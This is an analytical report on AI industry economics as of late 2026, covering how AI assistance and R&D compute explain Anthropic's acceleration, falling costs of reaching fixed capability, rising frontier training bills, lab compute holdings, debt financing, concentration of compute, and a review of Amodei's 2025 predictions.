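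Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has helped Anthropic's researchers but thinks METR gives it too much credit. Researchers with AI assistance have more ideas and write code faster, so they can use more chips to test those ideas, and Anthropic has good reason to provide them. He uses a model in which

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

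If AI multiplies effective labour by K, and Anthropic increases R&D compute by the same factor, progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. Labour then accounts for 55% of the effect and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

For a doubled pace, the shares work out as

1.36 (AI's help) × 1.28 (extra R&D compute) × 1.15 (other causes) ≈ 2

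AI's help by itself would have raised the pace by only about 36%.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is the weakest part of his argument. If chips were scarce or Anthropic needed them to serve customers, it may have added much less compute than he infers, and AI would then deserve more of the credit. Anthropic did at least have the money. By You's estimate, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

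If R&D compute grew fourfold a year, in line with spending, the formula implies that compute alone would multiply the pace of progress by 4^0.45, or about 1.9, every year. But Anthropic's pace was roughly steady from early 2024 to late 2025, so something must have offset most of that gain, presumably the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Compute can then account for the later speed-up only if R&D compute began to grow faster, or if that difficulty began to rise more slowly. A dated series of Anthropic's R&D compute would show which, but the company has published only totals that include compute used to serve customers.

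The three explanations make more sense as successive causes than as competing ones. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025, so heavier RL, a larger base model or both could have started the acceleration. AI assistance could then have become the main cause during 2026, with more R&D compute to make use of it. If so, a rival could reproduce the initial acceleration by spending on training, but to match Anthropic's present pace it would also need research models about as good as Anthropic's and the chips to run their experiments.

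## The cost of reaching the frontier at the end of 2026 and who can pay it

How much a rival has to pay to compete at the end of 2026 depends on the level of capability it is aiming for, because any fixed level gets cheaper to reach every year while the best model of the year gets more expensive to build.

### A fixed level of capability

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

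These are the costs of using a finished model. They fall when a company serves a model more efficiently or distils a large model into a small one, but neither step makes the large model cheaper to train.

There is less evidence on training costs, but in January 2025 people cited annual improvements of fourfold to tenfold. R1's final run, including its base model, cost a little under $6 million, so at those rates an equally good model would have cost between $70,000 and $400,000 by December 2026. Higher chip rental prices since then have offset a little of the saving.

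Magic, a start-up that wants to automate coding and AI research, reports a much larger saving in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It says it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. The run cost about $0.5 million and used about half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger, which predicted text better than any open base model. It calculates that matching that result with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

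Magic measured loss in bits per byte of text so that it could compare models with different tokenizers. It fitted a curve to the losses of its own runs, used the curve to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match another model's loss, and compared that with the compute the other model's developer used.

| Text | Saving against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Kimi K2 | Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
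|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 times | 31 times | 47 times |
| Recent research papers | 45 times | 41 times | 35 times |
| Solutions to unpublished maths problems | 127 times | 58 times | 15 times |

Magic ran this comparison itself, partly on its own codebase. It also gives low priority to subjects such as local news and sports, which a general-purpose developer has to cover. Some of the rival models are also old. If Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, as Moonshot claims, Magic's saving on code compared with K3 is about 12 times.

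Magic compared only base models, which is the main limitation in applying its result to the cost of a reasoning model. A lab that saved $20 million on pretraining would still have to pay for RL, though the lower loss would presumably make that RL more productive, as it did in the chess experiments. The $0.5 million also excludes the cost of the research. Magic's early attempts to scale up kept failing, and its eventual gain came from tens of separate changes to the architecture, data and training method.

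Some savings are also hard to find without a large budget. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new architecture multiplies efficiency by only 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab that can afford only the small run might discard the idea. Conversely, Magic found that many changes that helped tiny models did nothing for big ones.

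### Why the leader's bill rises anyway

Suppose better methods cut the cost of reaching any given level of capability tenfold each year, and the leader's best model costs $100 million. The leader wants its next model to reach a level that would take 40 times as much compute with the old methods. With the new methods, it takes only four times as much, so the model costs $400 million. If the leader does the same every year, the costs are as follows (all figures are invented).

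| Year | Cost of matching year 0's best model | Cost of matching last year's best model | Cost of this year's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | – | $100 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million | $400 million |
| 2 | $1 million | $40 million | $1.6 billion |
| 3 | $100,000 | $160 million | $6.4 billion |

By year 3, almost anyone can match the original model, and the leader's bill has grown 64-fold. A follower that stays a year behind pays a fortieth of what the leader pays, but its bill also quadruples every year. By the same arithmetic, staying four months behind, about the lag most measures show for open-weight models, costs 29% of what the leader pays. Real followers can pay less if they distil a rival's model or download a base model.

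The leading labs' actual spending has grown about as fast as in this example. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's spending is equivalent to close to $40 billion a year. Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold annually and OpenAI's about threefold.

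In April, OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend nearly $65 billion between them in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in *the great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's bill was $8.9 billion for the first half and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter bill matches its third and OpenAI sticks to its plan, the two companies will spend about $79 billion, a fifth more than they expected in April.

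Much of this spending pays for serving customers, so its growth overstates how fast the cost of building a frontier model is rising. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that total spending is rising even as each answer gets cheaper, because demand has grown faster than the cost of meeting it has fallen. But most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to R&D. That R&D compute cost at least $4.45 billion, ten times what the company spent on all its compute in 2023.

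### Does a frontier model need a billion-dollar training run?

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders overestimate what it takes to train Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification by McCandlish that the figure covers one model's training, including RL. The figure doesn't cover the experiments that led to the model. It is also unclear how Anthropic would count the training of a teacher model. If Anthropic trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one, the smaller model's training could take less than 10²⁶ FLOP even though it depended on a run that took more.

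The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more compute. He guesses that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and suspects that one of the smaller Opus models may have learned from Mythos.

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is far above Anthropic's figure. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest for any model. Training Astra would cost about $920 million at the cost per FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, or $2.1 billion on H800s at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

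Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 are about equally capable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's public index and Fable 5.1 scores 164. On another general index, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra five points behind Fable 5.1. So if Fable 5.1 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic got a similar result with about a tenth of Astra's training compute or less. If it used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic used about a third as much as Astra.

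Either way, Anthropic would be the more efficient trainer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company believes it is, though it can't see its competitors' figures. But the comparison is between Anthropic's own upper limit on training compute for unnamed models and an outside estimate for one rival model. Epoch AI has no estimate for about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading ones.

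McCandlish also had a policy reason to say that some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Laws in California and New York use that threshold to define frontier models, and Anthropic wants it lowered to 10²⁵. But the company had reasons to keep quiet, because the statement gives competitors useful information and could bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

Kaplan goes further and expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, as 机器之心 reports. He attributes most of the current gains to better algorithms, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If he is right, the final run could still cost a few hundred million dollars or less while the research behind it keeps getting more expensive.

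AI agents add to that cost. Epoch AI's list of company research includes a finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last a year, since usage would grow about 4,000-fold, but it shows how quickly a lab can find new uses for compute that aren't counted in a model's training total.

### Labs with more compute don't always have better models

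Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five American labs were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. It gives the totals in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. The table lists these estimates beside the models' results in 2026.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% range) | Results in 2026 |
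|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Behind the two leaders in agentic coding in May |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Fable 5.1 five points ahead of Astra on Artificial Analysis' index |
| Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Muse Spark 1.3 about level with Astra on a coding index |
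| xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Grok 4.6 at 20.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, against 57.9% for Astra |
| Amazon | Unknown | Ergo 175 days behind at release |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Not a frontier lab, in Lambert's view |
| Moonshot | No estimate | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind at release |

The ranges for the first four labs overlap, so their order by compute is uncertain. The order by capability is at least as uncertain, because the results come from different tests and dates. Google's entry in particular may be out of date.

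Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab that leads while spending less on compute. Its cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The real gap may have been wider, because Anthropic pays for the chips when Amazon or Google serves Claude to its own customers, whereas OpenAI's bill before 2026 left out the chips that served its models through Microsoft (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Adding those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%.

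Anthropic still had a lot of compute by any other standard, with around a million H100-equivalents. No lab with a small compute budget leads on general capability. Moonshot comes closest. The headings of a SemiAnalysis interview describe Chinese labs as needing less compute, but nobody has published an estimate of how much Moonshot uses.

Among the rich labs that trail the frontier, xAI is the most informative case. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, the first of the two data centres in its Colossus cluster, and part of the second. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than its whole compute bill for 2025. The deal suggests that xAI could not have turned those chips into a leading model of its own. But xAI may simply have preferred the income, and it is expanding the second data centre at the same time.

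Meta has had more success by spending heavily. In late 2025 it made frontier AI a priority, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them industry-leading amounts of compute. By September 2026 its Muse Spark 1.3 scored around 67 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, about level with Astra and close to Fable 5.1's 70. This suggests that a very rich company can get close to the frontier in about a year, at least in coding, though very few companies could do the same.

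Amazon and Microsoft can afford frontier training, so cost doesn't explain why their own models trail. A likely reason is that they already profit from the leading labs. In April, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's computing over the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

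### Paying with future revenue

Few companies have tens of billions of dollars to spare, but a lab doesn't need the money in advance. Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that investors supplied for it.

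About $34.5 billion of this is for Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest backed portion pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. The other $15.2 billion finances five data centres, and Google is supporting the rent.

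Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That holds for a lab whose suppliers expect it to become a huge customer. A university group or a small start-up cannot borrow against future payments of this size, and a company with steady but modest revenue would have trouble finding a supplier like Broadcom to back it.

The leaders' revenue has also grown to match their spending plans. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much as those two combined. They can't match a fourfold annual increase in spending for long on that revenue unless a parent company or the government pays.

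### Will two labs end up with most of the compute?

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* (2026), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues that the cost of computing determines which labs can reach the frontier. A megawatt of computing costs roughly $10–15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. It can therefore outbid companies that earn less, use the profit to rent more chips, train a better model and earn more again. A company that could make only $20 million from the same megawatt (a hypothetical figure) would have to drop out once the price passed $20 million.

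Public figures support the first step. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, and an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Dividing revenue by capacity gives $34 million per megawatt. The true average was lower because Anthropic added capacity in the five months between those dates, but its capacity would have had to double for the average to fall to about $17 million.

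Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about a third of the compute coming online in 2026, and according to the interview's title, they will hold most of the world's compute by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the two used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five labs together probably used less than half.

Suppose they started at 20%, the world's stock of AI chips triples every year, and they get a third of what is added in 2026. Their share at the end of 2026 is

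(20 + ⅓ × 200) ÷ 300 ≈ 29%

To hold half of the world's compute by the end of 2028, the two labs would need about 53% of everything added in 2027 and 2028. That is a big increase from a third, but less extreme than the starting share suggests, because so many of the world's chips will be new. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two labs' compute grows a third faster than the world's and passes half of the total in early 2029.

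The best evidence against Patel's argument is that Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and don't have to outbid other labs to use it. Google can give DeepMind as much compute as it likes and pay for it with advertising revenue. Patel's argument works only if owners rent to the highest bidder. They often do, since about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. But if Google decided that DeepMind was falling too far behind, it could rent less to DeepMind's rivals.

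The two leaders also can't outgrow everyone else indefinitely. Once they use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth from there would require investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If their growth slowed to the pace of production, their costs would rise more slowly, and followers might find it easier to keep up.

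Patel's argument that concentration will increase therefore seems stronger than the predicted date. Concentration would hurt other labs even before it was complete, because bidding raises the price for everyone. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026, and thinks the two labs are the most likely cause. A 30% rise hardly matters for a run that costs $300,000, but MiniMax, which spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, would lose almost a quarter of its experiments on the same budget.

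### How Amodei's predictions turned out

Amodei predicted in January 2025 that companies would raise spending on RL to hundreds of millions of dollars and then to billions. Spending reached hundreds of millions within six months if RL took about half of Grok 4's training budget. Spending on RL research as a whole has very likely reached billions. Anthropic spent around $5 billion on post-training in the third quarter of 2026 alone if post-training's share of its compute was anywhere near SemiAnalysis' figure of 55%. But the RL run for a typical released model doesn't cost billions. At 10% utilisation on H800s, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $560 million, so most of 2026's Claude models can't have had a billion-dollar RL run unless Anthropic pays far more per FLOP.

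Amodei also expected that the period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models would end rapidly. This has mostly turned out wrong. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had such models when he wrote. Nearly two years later, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon have them too, and Cursor and Cognition have strong coding models. Several of these companies are within about six months of the best on public benchmarks. The prediction looks better if "good" means level with the very best, since Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top places on the indexes above. It also looks better on private benchmarks, where open models trail by 8–10 months.

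His forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 has another year to run. He expected it to take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and he was right about the scale of the companies trying to build it. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and plans to spend $50 billion this year. Training a single model still takes much less. A million H100s at 25% utilisation could do all of the training Epoch AI estimates for Astra in about 44 days.

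Amodei's last prediction was that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. Nobody can check this until the models exist, and it is unclear whether China will fall short of millions of chips. According to the same SemiAnalysis interview, China gets less than 10% of new compute. If the world's stock triples in 2026 from about 20 million H100-equivalents, China's share of the increase would be less than 4 million. That could still give China as a whole millions of chips' worth of compute, though no one has shown that any single Chinese lab has that much. The best American models are currently months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is a much smaller advantage than the exclusive possession Amodei had in mind.
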